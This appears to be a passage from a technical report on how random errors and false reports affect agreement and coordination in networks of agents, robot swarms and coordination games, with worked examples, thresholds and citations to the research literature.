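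The effect of random error depends heavily on group size. In the two triangles, one blue member who turns red at the right moment can turn the rest of its triangle red. The member linked to the other triangle then sees two reds and one blue and switches, and the third member follows them both. In the groups of five, a single real change of colour is never enough, whatever its timing. Two members without outside links have to turn red together before the linked member sees a red majority. So a bot that occasionally makes an odd choice could break the deadlock between the triangles but not between the groups of five.

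### Noise that merges frozen opinions

In some models where opinions are numbers, noise is certain to bring the group to agreement. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, opinions lie between 0 and 1, and each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with the average of all opinions within a fixed distance ε of it, its own included. Starnini and colleagues describe how a small ε, or confidence bound, splits the group into clusters, and how raising the bound does not always bring it closer to consensus. *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) restates the basic result that opinions stop changing after a finite number of steps, and any remaining clusters are more than ε apart. For example, if ε is 0.2 and half the group is at 0.35 and half at 0.60, then without noise the two halves never influence each other.

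Su, Chen and Hong (2015), in *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, added a small random amount to every agent's opinion at every step. They proved that if no disturbance exceeds ε/2, all opinions eventually come within ε of one another and stay there, whatever the starting opinions. They call this quasi-consensus. In their simulation, 20 agents with ε = 0.2 settled into three clusters without noise. Adding noise of up to 0.02 in either direction merged the clusters into one.

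Random disturbances do not quite cancel out within a cluster, so its average opinion drifts. With ten agents and disturbances of up to 0.02, the average moves by about 0.004 per step in a random direction. If two such clusters are 0.25 apart, drift would typically change the gap by 0.05 in about a hundred steps, which is enough to bring them within range of each other if the gap narrows. If it widens instead, the clusters still meet eventually, because opinions must stay between 0 and 1.

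The limit is ε/2 because people who are all within ε of each other compute the same average, and disturbances of at most ε/2 up or down then leave them no more than ε apart. They therefore average together again in the next step. Larger disturbances can push someone out of range. Su and colleagues proved that, for ε up to 1/3, agreement always breaks up eventually if disturbances beyond ε/2 can occur in both directions.

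However, the drift that merges the clusters continues after they agree, so the shared opinion wanders over the whole range, repeatedly reaching 0 and 1. That would be fine for a group that only needs to agree, but not for one that needs to agree on the correct opinion.

The result depends on opinions being bounded. *Properties of Quasi-synchronization Time of High-dimensional Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics* (Su, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to opinions on several subjects at once. With bounded opinions, the expected time to agreement is finite for any number of subjects. Without bounds, agreement is still certain for one or two subjects, but the expected time is infinite for some starting positions. With three or more subjects, clusters that start far enough apart may never meet.

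The noise in these models changes an agent's actual opinion, and everyone in range sees the new opinion accurately. The noise is random behaviour, like the bots' odd moves, so the theorems have little bearing on false reports.

### When noise favours the better answer

False messages themselves can help robot swarms. Zakir, Dorigo and Reina (2024), in *Miscommunication between robots can improve group accuracy in best-of-n decision-making*, studied swarms that had to find the better of two options. The robots used cross-inhibition, a rule based on how honeybees choose a nest site. A robot that hears a message for the other option becomes undecided, and only undecided robots adopt a choice they hear from others. The rule produces very stable agreement, which is a problem if the swarm has agreed on the worse option. In mathematical models and in experiments with 100 simulated robots and 50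 real ones, a certain amount of miscommunication made the swarm's decisions more accurate.

A follow-up study, *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025), explains why, using models, simulations and 24 runs with 50 real robots. In one task, the robots had to work out which of two colours covered more of the floor. They announced their choice for longer when they rated it more highly, so the better option was announced for longer. A robot sometimes updated its choice using information other than its peers' real opinions, such as its own reading of a floor tile. In the models, corrupted messages and stubborn robots have the same effect.

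Without such interference, a swarm using cross-inhibition could settle on either option and stay there. As interference grew, the worse option stopped being stable before the better one did. The swarm was most accurate at that point, because only the better option was still stable. More interference then just weakened the majority.

In the floor-colour runs, the errors were slightly biased towards the more common colour, because a robot that looked at a random tile was more likely to see that colour. For one pair of options, the odds were about 52 to 48. Unbiased errors should have a similar effect, because the worse option is advertised less and so has less support to lose, but the bias probably helped.

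How much outside information a swarm could tolerate also depended heavily on its update rule. Zakir and colleagues also tested swarms that used a version of the copying rule. When the options differed in quality by 8%, these swarms kept a stable majority only if 5% or fewer of their updates came from outside information. Swarms using cross-inhibition kept a clear majority up to about 17%, or 40% if robots also became undecided when outside information contradicted their choice.

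Errors can also favour the worse option. *Occasional errors can benefit coordination* (Gächter, 2017), a commentary on Shirado and Christakis, contrasts their puzzle with the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a rabbit, which either can catch alone. If half a stag is worth 3 and a rabbit is worth 2, hunting the stag is the better choice only when the other hunter is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. In a large group where everyone hunts stag, errors by just over a third of the members are enough to make the rest switch to rabbits, while switching back would take errors by more than two-thirds. Over time, random errors therefore push the group towards rabbits, the safe but poorer choice. Gächter notes that experiments confirm this in large groups where everyone plays with everyone else. On large networks where people play only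 with their neighbours, groups often agree on the stag.

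## How much misreporting can a group stand before agreement collapses?

Zakir and colleagues' robots kept a clear majority until interference passed a threshold that depended on the rule the robots followed. For simple rules, this threshold can be calculated if the group is large and fully mixed, meaning that every agent is equally likely to draw a report from any member. The three-sample majority rule is the standard example.

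Suppose blue is ahead, and let m be its lead, the blue share minus the red share. With 60% blue and 40% red, m is 0.2. Misreports shrink the lead that agents see to κm on average. At f = 0.1, κ is 0.8, so the apparent lead is 0.16 and a random report shows blue 58% of the time. In general that probability is q = (1 + κm)/2. An agent picks blue if at least two of its three reports show blue, which has probability 3q² − 2q³. Putting in q and turning the result back into a lead gives the lead one round later:

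m′ = (3/2)κm − (1/2)κ³m³

In the example, blue's share rises from 60% to 61.9%. With f at 0.2 instead, it falls to 59.0%.

When the lead is small, the cubic term hardly matters and each round multiplies the lead by about (3/2)κ. The lead grows only if this factor is above 1, so κ must exceed 2/3 and f must be below 1/6. The 3/2 is the average number of reports that can decide an agent's choice when the group is nearly evenly split. Each of the three reports is decisive only if the other two disagree, which happens about half the time.

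Below the threshold, the lead grows until the cubic term stops it. Setting m′ equal to m gives the steady lead, √((3κ − 2)/κ³).

| f | κ | Growth of a small lead per round | Steady majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | × 1.50 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | × 1.35 | 99% |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | × 1.20 | 94% |
| 0.15 | 0.70 | × 1.05 | 77% |
| 1/6 | 0.67 | × 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | × 0.90 | 50% |

As the misreport rate f rises, the majority shrinks slowly at first and then very fast. It falls by 6 percentage points as f goes from 0 to 0.10, and by 27 points as f goes from 0.15 to 1/6. A group could therefore run well for years at a misreport rate of 12% or 13% with little sign that it was close to losing its majority.

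### What the theorem guarantees

The formula describes average behaviour. Real groups are finite and subject to chance, so showing that they follow the formula requires a proof. d'Amore and Ziccardi proved this for complete networks, with the same threshold.

When misreporting is below the threshold, a group of n agents that starts with a lead of the order of √(n log n) (about 83 for a thousand agents, or 542 against 458) reaches the steady lead in a number of rounds proportional to log n. The option that started ahead wins, and the group stays close to the steady lead for at least n^c rounds, where c is a positive constant. With a smaller starting lead, the group still tips towards one option about as quickly, but it may be either one. Above the threshold, even a group that starts unanimous loses its lead in a number of rounds proportional to log n. The remaining lead is of the order of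 √n, about 32 for a thousand agents, and the option in the majority keeps changing.

These results hold "with high probability", which means that the chance of failure is at most 1/n^c for some positive c. That chance vanishes as the group grows, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is small for any particular group. One step in the proof bounds the chance of failure by n to the power −γ²ε⁴/32, where ε is how closely the lead must match its steady value and γ is the size of the lead in units of √(n log n). With γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound for a million agents is 0.99996, which is too high to be useful. The true chance of failure is surely far lower, because proofs of this kind use loose bounds, but for a group of a given size, the formula and simulations are better guides than the theorem.

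The threshold applies to majorities, and unanimity is much harder to reach. At the 94% share that goes with f = 0.10, a group of sixteen agents would all match in the next round about 38% of the time, but for a thousand agents the chance is about one in 10²⁶. So even well below the threshold, a small group is regularly unanimous for a short time, and a large one practically never is.

Extending Jones and Christakis's results in a straight line gives zero success at about f = 0.16, very close to 1/6. The match is almost certainly a coincidence, because their players needed unanimity, had four fixed neighbours each and disagreed about which colour was better, and the formula includes none of these conditions.

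### More reports, or a better memory

Agents who look at more reports can tolerate more noise. With five reports, each one is decisive when the other four split two against two, which has probability 3/8, so a small lead grows by a factor of 5 × 3/8 × κ. The same calculation works for any odd number of reports.

| Reports per round | Chance that one report is decisive | Growth of a small lead without noise | Noise threshold f |
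|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | × 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | × 1.50 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 3/8 | × 1.88 | 0.233 |
| 7 | 5/16 | × 2.19 | 0.271 |
| 101 | 0.08 | × 8.04 | 0.438 |

If agents break ties with a coin flip, drawing an even number of reports is no better than drawing one fewer. Cruciani, Quattropani and colleagues (2020) proved in *Phase Transition of the k-Majority Dynamics in Biased Communication Models* that drawing four reports gives exactly the same probabilities as drawing three, just as drawing two is equivalent to copying one.

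These thresholds were studied in computing before they were applied to opinions. In the 1950s John von Neumann asked how a computer could be reliable if its parts were not, and proposed running each step three times and taking the majority. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, extended the analysis to majorities of any odd size and obtained the thresholds above. For large samples, the reliability each report needs is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of reports, so halving the necessary κ takes about four times as many reports.

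In Sun's setting, the three inputs arrive intact, but the part that takes the majority sometimes gives the wrong answer. The equivalent in a group is behavioural randomness, where each agent's final choice is flipped with probability f. The threshold is the same as for misreports because both processes alternate between taking a majority and introducing random errors, and differ only in which step comes first. The majority is smaller with flipped choices, however. At f = 0.10, 85% of agents hold the leading colour, compared with 94% under misreports.

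If agents have no memory, apparently no rule for combining three noisy reports tolerates more misreporting than the majority rule. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, recounts a result by William Evans and Leonard Schulman on circuits in which each part's output feeds only one other part. Above the noise thresholds in the table, such circuits cannot compute every function reliably, whatever kind of part they use. In a very large group, the reports behind one agent's choice branch in much the same way, since two agents rarely draw the same source. The analogy is loose, but it suggests that no memoryless rule using three reports can sustain agreement when the misreporting rate is above 1/6.

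Memory raises this limit. Suppose an agent draws only two reports and counts its own current choice as the third vote. Without noise, the group's average step is the same as under the three-sample rule. With noise, the agent's own vote is still always accurate, so a small lead grows by a factor of (1 + 2κ)/2 and the threshold is κ = 1/2, or f = 0.25. d'Amore and Ziccardi also found evidence for this value in simple experiments. At f = 0.20, where the three-sample rule loses any majority, this rule keeps 87% of the group on one colour.

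### Why copying has no threshold

An agent that copies one random report becomes blue with probability (1 + κm)/2, so the lead becomes m′ = κm. Nothing amplifies the lead, so any noise eventually erases it. At f = 0.05, a unanimously blue group would be 67% blue after ten rounds and almost evenly split after fifty.

Small groups behave differently, because chance alone can produce a majority. Ants with two identical food sources crowd around one, then after a while move to the other, and people choosing between restaurants do something similar. Kirman (1993), in *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment*, modelled this with ants that recruit one another at random. The crowding is part of the model's equilibrium and does not depend on the ants having a reason to prefer either source. Granovsky and Madras (1995), in *The noisy voter model*, studied the copying rule with spontaneous changes of opinion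 and derived exact formulas for it. The phase transition they describe occurs at zero noise.

Carro, Toral and San Miguel (2016), in *The noisy voter model on complex networks*, count four lines of research, from chemistry to finance, that arrived at the noisy voter model largely unaware of one another. In this model, each agent changes its mind spontaneously at rate a and copies others at rate h. In a fully connected group of N agents, the outcome depends on how a compares with h/N. When a is below h/N, nearly everyone will most probably hold the same option at any given moment, though the favoured option changes from time to time. When a is above h/N, an even split is most likely. When a equals h/N, every division of the group is equally likely.

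With misreports in this model, a blue agent that copies a random report turns red at rate f + κ × (the red share), so a is f and h is κ. The critical rate is then f = 1/(N + 2), which is 5.6% for 16 agents who update one at a time and 0.1% for a thousand. *Universality of noise-induced transitions in nonlinear voter models* (2025) also gives a critical rate of 1/N, in its own units, for the standard model. Starnini and colleagues note that the transition disappears in an infinite population.

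The majorities that appear below this rate depend little on the group's initial choices. A group of 16 with 2% misreports will usually look united, but after a long time it might well be united on the other option. By contrast, under the three-sample rule, a large group below its threshold keeps its original majority for a very long time.

### Noise as a set of stubborn members

Misreports act like stubborn members split evenly between the two sides. In a group of 1,000 agents, 700 of them blue, with f at 0.1, a random report shows blue with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. If all reports were true but the group also had 125 members who are always blue and 125 who are always red, a random report would show blue with probability (700 + 125)/1,250, which is also 0.66. The 1,000 agents choose only on the basis of these reports, so they behave the same way in both groups.

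d'Amore and colleagues proved this in general for complete networks. A replacement rate of r has the same effect as r/(1 − r) stubborn members for every ordinary one. At f = 0.05 that is one for every nine, and at the three-sample threshold it is one for every two. The majority rule can therefore cope with a surprising number of fanatics, provided that they are evenly divided.

Under the copying rule, misreporting at the critical rate of 1/(N + 2) is equivalent to having two stubborn members, one on each side, whatever the size of the group. Those two members are enough to prevent the group from tending towards agreement.

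The equivalence between misreports and stubborn agents depends on agents drawing from the whole group at random. On a fixed network, a stubborn neighbour is there every round, whereas a misreport may be gone the next time the agent looks.

Results are weaker when an adversary can pick its targets than when misreports are random. *Limit Laws for Consensus Protocols on the Complete Graph* (Becker and Panagiotou, 2026) works out how many rounds majority rules with samples of any fixed size need to reach full agreement. The results still hold if an adversary alters some agents' opinions in every round, as long as the number of altered agents grows more slowly than √n. In a group of a million, √n is a thousand, or 0.1% of the members. Random misreporting at f = 0.1 affects 10% of reports, but the group then reaches only near-consensus.

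### Allowing agents to be undecided

The undecided-state rule gives agents a third state between blue and red. In each round, an agent looks at one random member. In the table below, the rows are the agent's current state, the columns are the state it sees, and the entries are its next state.

| | Sees undecided | Sees blue | Sees red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is undecided** | undecided | blue | red |
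| **Is blue** | blue | blue | undecided |
| **Is red** | red | undecided | red |

A blue agent becomes red only after seeing red twice without seeing blue in between. This rule resembles the cross-inhibition rule, modelled on honeybees, that Zakir and colleagues used in their robots.

d'Amore and colleagues let noise turn any of the three messages into either of the others. Call the probability of each false reading e, so that a message arrives intact with probability 1 − 2e. If u is the share of undecided agents, each round multiplies the lead on average by

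1 − e + (1 − 3e)u

Undecided agents make the lead grow, because they join whichever colour they see and they see the leading colour more often. When the two colours are level and e is 1/6, the undecided share settles at one third. The lead is then multiplied each round by 1 − 1/6 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1, so the threshold is e = 1/6. d'Amore and colleagues proved that a large lead appears quickly and lasts when e is below this threshold. Even a unanimous group loses its majority when e is above it. For e = 0.1, they proved that the lead stays above a third of the group. Solving their equations for the steady state gives a much larger lead, with about 83% blue, 2% red and 14% undecided.

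The three-sample rule also fails at 1/6, but the two figures measure noise differently. D'Amore and Ziccardi compared the rules by replacement rate and concluded that the undecided-state rule is more robust, even though each of its agents sees one message per round instead of three.

| Measured at the threshold | Three-sample majority | Undecided-state |
|---|---|---|
| Blue appears as red | 1/6 | 1/6 |
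| Blue appears as anything else | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Replacement rate r | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Reliability κ = 1 − r | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Half of the false readings of a blue agent show it as undecided, and these do little damage because a blue agent that sees an undecided one stays blue. But the noise also makes undecided agents appear to support blue or red, which cannot happen under a rule with two options.

A fairer comparison would give both rules the same faulty channel. Suppose undecided members stay silent, silence always comes through correctly, and noise can only swap blue and red, with probability f. A small lead is then multiplied by 1 − f(1 − u) + κu. With u again at one third, the threshold is f = 1/4, against 1/6 for the three-sample rule, so d'Amore and Ziccardi's conclusion still holds. The threshold is also 1/4 for agents who count their own choice as a vote, which makes sense because an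 undecided-state agent also relies on its current state.

### Errors that lean one way

So far the errors have been fair to both colours. Suppose instead that red reports always arrive correctly but blue ones appear red with probability f. Perhaps a form records "no" whenever someone leaves it blank. If b is the blue share, a random report shows blue with probability (1 − f)b. Write c for 1 − f. Under the three-sample rule, the blue share in the next round is

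b′ = 3c²b² − 2c³b³

One steady state is b = 0, where everyone is red. Any other must satisfy 2c³b² − 3c²b + 1 = 0. This quadratic has real solutions only if 9c⁴ ≥ 8c³, which means c must be at least 8/9. A blue majority therefore cannot last once f exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. When the errors are symmetric, the limit is 1/6.

The group does worse with one-sided errors, even though there are fewer of them, because red members are always reported correctly. Under symmetric noise, some of the red minority appear blue, which helps the majority recover.

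The collapse is also more sudden. When f is below 1/9, the quadratic has two solutions. The larger is the share at which a blue majority settles, and the smaller is the share it must start with to survive.

| f (blue seen as red) | Blue must start above | Blue settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59% | 99% |
| 0.10 | 74% | 93% |
| 0.11 | 81% | 87% |
| 0.12 | no share is enough | 0% |

Symmetric errors gradually shrink a majority to 50% as the misreporting rate f nears its threshold. With one-sided errors, blue still holds about 84% of the group when f reaches 1/9, but just above that rate everyone ends up red. At f = 0.10, a group that starts 70% blue also ends up entirely red, although with symmetric errors 70% would easily be enough to keep blue in the majority.

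Cruciani and colleagues proved that this threshold applies to any network in which even the least connected member's number of neighbours grows faster than log n. In their model, an outside agent tries to overturn the majority by corrupting reports. Below the threshold, this takes more rounds than any fixed power of n, while above it, a constant number of rounds is enough. The threshold rises towards 50% as the number of reports increases. Solving the corresponding equations gives about 16.5% for five reports and 19.9% for seven. When the agent changed members' choices directly instead of their reports, the threshold was the same, but the surviving majority was smaller. Under the copying rule, there was no threshold for either kind of attack, and the majority was lost within a constant number of rounds.

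Agents who need more evidence before switching can withstand much more misreporting. *A Phase Transition for Opinion Dynamics with Competing Biases* (Capannoli, Cruciani and colleagues, 2025) studies agents who start out red and read two random reports from the members they follow. They turn blue only if both reports show blue. Each report shows blue with probability p, whatever the truth, and is accurate otherwise, so p is the one-sided f of the previous paragraphs with the colours swapped. If everyone follows six others, red survives until p reaches 0.477, more than four times the limit of the three-sample rule. As p rises towards that point, red's share falls gradually, to about 78% of the group at p = 0.3 and 20% at p = 0.45.

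The threshold depends on the network only through an average that compares how many members each agent follows with how many follow it. In simulations with 10,000 agents, Capannoli and colleagues also tried a network in which half the agents had ten followers and followed two, while the other half had two followers and followed ten. That lowered the threshold to 0.429, so at p = 0.45 red died out, although it survived on the network where everyone followed six.

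But agents who turn red as soon as they see one red report will also resist a real change as firmly as a misreported one. If every report were accurate and all agents updated at once, the blue share would be squared in each round, and a group that was 90% blue would be only 3% blue after five rounds.

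## How do false reports change play in a coordination game?

The majority rules of the previous section don't account for how much is at stake. An agent with 51 blue neighbours out of 100 turns blue as surely as one with 100, and matching on blue is never worth more than matching on red. Under logit choice, described at the start of this report, an agent is more likely to pick blue when blue's lead in points, Δ, is larger, and β sets how sharply the agent responds to that lead.

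### Counting matched links

Suppose an agent earns one point for each neighbour that shares its colour, and agents update one at a time in random order. When an agent changes colour, only its own links are affected, so the number of matched links in the whole network changes by exactly the number of points the agent gains or loses. Game theorists call a quantity with this property a potential function.

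The number of matched links also determines how often the group is in each state in the long run, with probability proportional to exp(β × matched links). Suppose two states differ only in Ann's colour, with five matched links in one and seven in the other. When Ann updates, she is e^(2β) times as likely to pick the colour that gives seven as the one that gives five. If the group is in the seven-link state e^(2β) times as often as the five-link state, moves between them balance. The same holds for every pair of states that differ in one agent's colour, so these proportions don't change over time.

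Physicists call this pattern a Gibbs distribution, with 1/β as the temperature. Konno and Ioannides (2018), in *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games*, credit the economist Lawrence Blume with recognising its connection to logit choice.

In the two linked triangles from the start of this report, seven links match when the group is unanimous and six when one triangle is blue and the other red. At β = 2, each unanimous state is e² = 7.4 times as likely as each split. Across all 64 possible states, the group is unanimous 79% of the time and split between the triangles 11% of the time. At β = 0.5 it is unanimous only 14% of the time. The two unanimous states still have the most matches, but at a low β matches carry too little weight for these states to outweigh the 62 others.

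The formula depends on agents updating one at a time. Two linked agents with β = 2 then match 88% of the time in the long run. If they always update together, they match only half the time, because each responds to a colour that the other may be about to change.

### Agents who respond to averaged reports

Akyol and Vasconcelos add misreports to this game in two ways. In the first, messages travel much faster than agents make choices, so an agent effectively receives many reports from each neighbour and responds to the average.

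An agent with d neighbours then sees a blue neighbour as blue with probability 1 − f, and a red neighbour as blue with probability f. Its average score for blue is fd + κ × (number of blue neighbours), and its average score for red is fd + κ × (number of red neighbours). The fd terms cancel when the agent compares the two scores, leaving a lead of κΔ instead of Δ. The agent therefore behaves exactly as if its reports were true and its β were βκ.

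The long-run formula likewise becomes exp(βκ × matched links). A group with β = 2 and f = 0.1 behaves exactly like one with perfect reports and β = 1.6. The table shows the effect on the two triangles when β = 2.

| f | βκ | Unanimous | One triangle of each colour | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 73% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 66% | 13% | 21% |
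| 0.20 | 1.2 | 47% | 14% | 38% |

Misreporting acts like extra randomness in choice. It helps the group get out of gridlock but also makes it leave unanimity more often. When the triangles are split, the group escapes if one of the two linked members switches, and that member loses a point by switching. The chance that a linked member switches on its turn rises from 12% without misreporting to 17% at f = 0.1.

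Agents can make up for false reports by responding more sharply. At f = 0.1, β = 2.5 gives exactly the same long-run behaviour as β = 2 with true reports. At f = 0.25, the same result would require β = 4.

Akyol and Vasconcelos also show that a group of n agents falls short of the greatest possible number of matched links by at most n × ln 2/(βκ) on average. For 100 agents with β = 2 and f = 0.1, this limit is 43 links, but the true shortfall is about 17 if those agents form a ring.

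The result extends to networks where some links are more reliable than others. Each link then counts in proportion to its own κ, as long as it is equally reliable in both directions. In Jones and Christakis's game, for example, links to the leaders would count fully and the other links would count at 0.9 or 0.8.

### Agents who respond to a single report

In the second case, an agent gets one report from each neighbour and chooses as if every report were true. A sharp agent does much worse here than in the first case, even though the misreport rate is the same.

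Take an agent with four blue neighbours, β = 2 and f = 0.1. With true reports, blue leads by 4 points and the agent picks red 0.03% of the time. With averaged reports the lead is 3.2, and the agent picks red 0.17% of the time. With single reports the figure is 3.3%, about twenty times higher:

| False reports | How often | Apparent lead for blue | Chance of picking red | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
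| 0 | 65.6% | 4 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 2 | 1.8% | 0.52% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0 | 50% | 2.43% |
| 3 or 4 | 0.4% | −2 or −4 | 98% or more | 0.36% |

The average apparent lead is still 3.2, but the agent chooses before the errors in the reports have averaged out. At a lead of 4 it is almost certain to pick blue, so a larger apparent lead can hardly improve its choice, while a tie gives it only a 50% chance of picking blue. Ties are rare, but they cause nearly three quarters of the mistakes.

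When β is small, the order hardly matters, because the agent's chance of picking blue is almost linear in the lead and so lucky and unlucky reports cancel out. The next table gives the chance that the same agent picks red at f = 0.1.

| β | True reports | Averaged reports | Single reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.1% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 16.8% | 18.4% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
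| 2 | 0.03% | 0.17% | 3.3% |
| 5 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.8% |

Akyol and Vasconcelos proved this agreement at small β for any network. They also proved that a group using single reports settles into one long-run pattern whatever its starting colours. In general, though, that pattern has no formula like the one for averaged reports. The agent in the example shows the difficulty, because no single β with true reports would reproduce its error rates. The matching value is 0.84 when all four neighbours are blue and 0.88 when three are blue and one is red.

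A ring is an exception because each agent has only two neighbours. When they differ, the agent is equally likely to choose either colour. Its behaviour therefore depends only on how often it goes against two neighbours who agree, and at β = 2 and f = 0.1 it acts exactly like an agent with true reports and β = 1.02.

As the bottom row of the table shows, an agent using averaged reports can overcome noise by responding more sharply, but an agent using single reports cannot get below 2.8%, however large its β. To do better, it needs better information, which it could get by asking each neighbour several times, for instance. Players in Jones and Christakis's game were probably closer to the single-report case, since each false colour stayed on screen for 15 seconds.

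For an agent that uses single reports, missing reports are much less harmful than false ones, even when κ is the same. An agent that averages reports does equally well with 20% of reports missing or 10% false. At these rates, an agent using single reports, with four blue neighbours and β = 2, picks red 0.8% of the time when reports are missing and 3.3% when they are false. This is because missing reports can reduce blue's lead to zero but, unlike false ones, cannot put red ahead.

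### The simulations

Akyol and Vasconcelos simulated 100 agents on four networks: a ring, a 10-by-10 grid, a random network in which each pair had an 8% chance of being linked, and a star with one agent linked to all the others. They tried misreport rates of up to 20% and missing-report rates of up to 50%. They ran each setting 25 times and measured the average number of matched links once the group had settled.

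At β = 0.5, groups using single reports and groups using averaged reports did about equally well. At β = 2, groups using averaged reports had more matched links on every network, under both kinds of noise, and their results varied less from run to run. The gap widened when some links were much less reliable than others, especially on networks with a hub. In a star, everyone's next choice depends on the hub's choice, so a false report to the hub matters more than one to anyone else.

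False reports cause a meaningful but limited loss of coordination on the ring. At β = 2, an average of 88 of the 100 links match when all reports are true. At f = 0.1, the average falls to 83 with averaged reports and 74 with single reports.

These simulations test the mathematics well, but they can't show whether people or machines choose the way the logit formula assumes.

### When one colour pays more

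So far the two colours have been equally good, and misreports have hurt both equally. Now suppose matching on blue earns a points and matching on red earns b, where a > b, while a mismatch still earns nothing. False reports then shift play towards blue.

Let x be the share of an agent's neighbours who are blue. On average, the share that appears blue is f + κx. If the agent takes this at face value, blue seems worth a(f + κx) per neighbour and red seems worth b(1 − f − κx). Blue looks better once x exceeds

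[b(1 − f) − af] / [κ(a + b)]

With a = 2 and b = 1, the agent needs a third of its neighbours on blue to pick blue when reports are true, but only 29% at f = 0.1 and 22% at f = 0.2. At f = 1/3 it needs none, and above that it picks blue even if every neighbour has chosen red.

This happens because misreports pull what the agent sees towards an even split, which favours the better-paid colour. The fd that cancelled when the colours paid equally is now worth afd points for blue and bfd for red, giving blue a bonus of f(a − b)d. Missing reports produce no such bonus because they cannot show a colour that nobody chose, so they leave the tipping point at a third.

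Whether the tilt helps the players depends on the game. In the stag hunt described earlier, hunting rabbit is the safe choice and the better one when neighbours are evenly split, so misreports make players more likely to hunt rabbit.

| f | Neighbours on blue needed to choose blue (2 points against 1) | Neighbours on stag needed to choose stag (3 points against a safe 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% |
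| 0.1 | 29% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 92% |
| 1/3 | 0% | 100% |

In both games, noise moves the tipping point further from 50%. If the tipping point starts at exactly 50%, as it does when the two colours have equal payoffs, noise doesn't change it.

The tilt disappears if agents know f and correct for it. At f = 0.1, a neighbourhood that is one third blue looks 36.7% blue on average, so an agent who knows this chooses blue only once it sees 36.7%. The tilt also depends on errors being symmetric. If blue sometimes appears as red but red never appears as blue, the tipping point at f = 0.1 rises to 37%, and noise favours the colour with the lower payoff.

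Agents who respond to single reports are much easier to mislead into switching colour. Suppose an agent always picks the colour that seems to pay more and has four red neighbours. Two false reports will make it choose blue, because two blue matches seem to pay 4 points and two red ones 2. At f = 0.1, at least two of the four reports are false 5.2% of the time. An agent with four blue neighbours turns red only if at least three reports are false, which happens 0.37% of the time.

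The previous section's method shows how this affects a large, fully mixed group in which everyone draws four random reports. With true reports, a mostly red group turns blue only if more than 23% of agents start out blue. At f = 0.05, that threshold falls to 12%. From about f = 0.055, blue takes over from any starting point. If agents averaged their reports instead, red could survive up to f = 1/3, about six times as high.

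### Which convention do random mistakes select?

Economists had asked a similar question about random mistakes in choice rather than false reports. When a game has two stable conventions, there is no obvious way to predict from theory which one a group will adopt. In 1993, several economists proposed letting agents occasionally make mistakes and seeing which convention the group follows most often.

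*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite group whose members usually move towards whatever is doing better but sometimes change at random. In large groups, the risk-dominant option prevails in the long run. This is the option with the higher expected payoff when the other player is equally likely to choose either. If both options have the same worst payoff, as when any mismatch gives zero, the risk-dominant option also gives the higher payoff when everyone chooses it. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players respond to incomplete information about past play, and when mistakes are very rare, the group typically keeps to one convention almost all of the time.

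The argument rests on counting mistakes, as in the stag hunt. In a group of 30 agents who all play with one another, with blue paying 2 and red paying 1, it takes about ten simultaneous mistakes to switch the group from all red to blue, and about twenty to switch it back. When each agent errs 1% of the time, the switch to red is roughly 10²⁰ times rarer than the switch to blue, so over a long enough time the group is nearly always blue. But even the switch to blue would take about four trillion rounds.

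When blue and red have the same payoff, it takes as many mistakes to switch the group from blue to red as from red to blue, so mistakes favour neither colour. On a network, the group may also get stuck before reaching consensus. *Insights into the Structured Coordination Game with Neutral Options through Simulation* (McAlister and Fefferman, 2024) lists every stable state on networks of up to seven members, assuming that all options have the same payoff and that members keep their current choice when options tie. Consensus was the only stable state on fewer than half of the connected networks with six members.

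Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, studied players who interact only with a few neighbours. In a follow-up, Blume showed that such groups can reach the risk-dominant option without continual mistakes if players update in a random order and each picks the best response to its neighbours.

With logit choice, the potential function determines which state the group favours. When blue and red matches have different payoffs, a and b, the potential is a × (blue matches) + b × (red matches). *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies another version of the stag hunt, assuming that agents see their neighbours correctly. Attempting the joint task earns 1 for each neighbour who also attempts it, minus θ for every neighbour, while staying out earns nothing. On any connected network, the potential is highest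 when everyone attempts the task if θ is below ½, and when nobody does if θ is above ½. As β grows, the group spends nearly all its time in the state with the highest potential. For a given β, adding links makes unanimity more likely.

Suppose agents take averaged reports at face value, and blue has a payoff of 2 and red 1. False reports then make it easier for the group to leave red, because fewer members need to be blue before the rest want to follow, but they don't change the long-run odds between the two unanimous states. In the two triangles, all-blue has a potential 7 points higher than all-red. With f = 0.1, reduced reliability shrinks that advantage to 5.6 points, but blue's bonus of 0.1 for each neighbour adds 0.1 × 14 = 1.4, which brings it back to 7. The two effects cancel on any network and for any f. With missing reports there is no bonus, so the advantage stays at 5.6.

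One weakness of the 1993 approach is that it doesn't explain why agents make mistakes. Blume pointed out in *How Noise Matters* that this is acceptable only if the results don't depend much on the kind of noise. They might for the 30 agents. If agents err once in 10,000 choices when the whole group is red, but once in 100 when it is all blue, ten mistakes in the red group are about as unlikely as twenty in the blue group. A bigger difference would make red the long-run outcome. Single reports do cause unequal mistake rates (5.2% and 0.37% above), although in that game the inequality reinforces the choice of blue.

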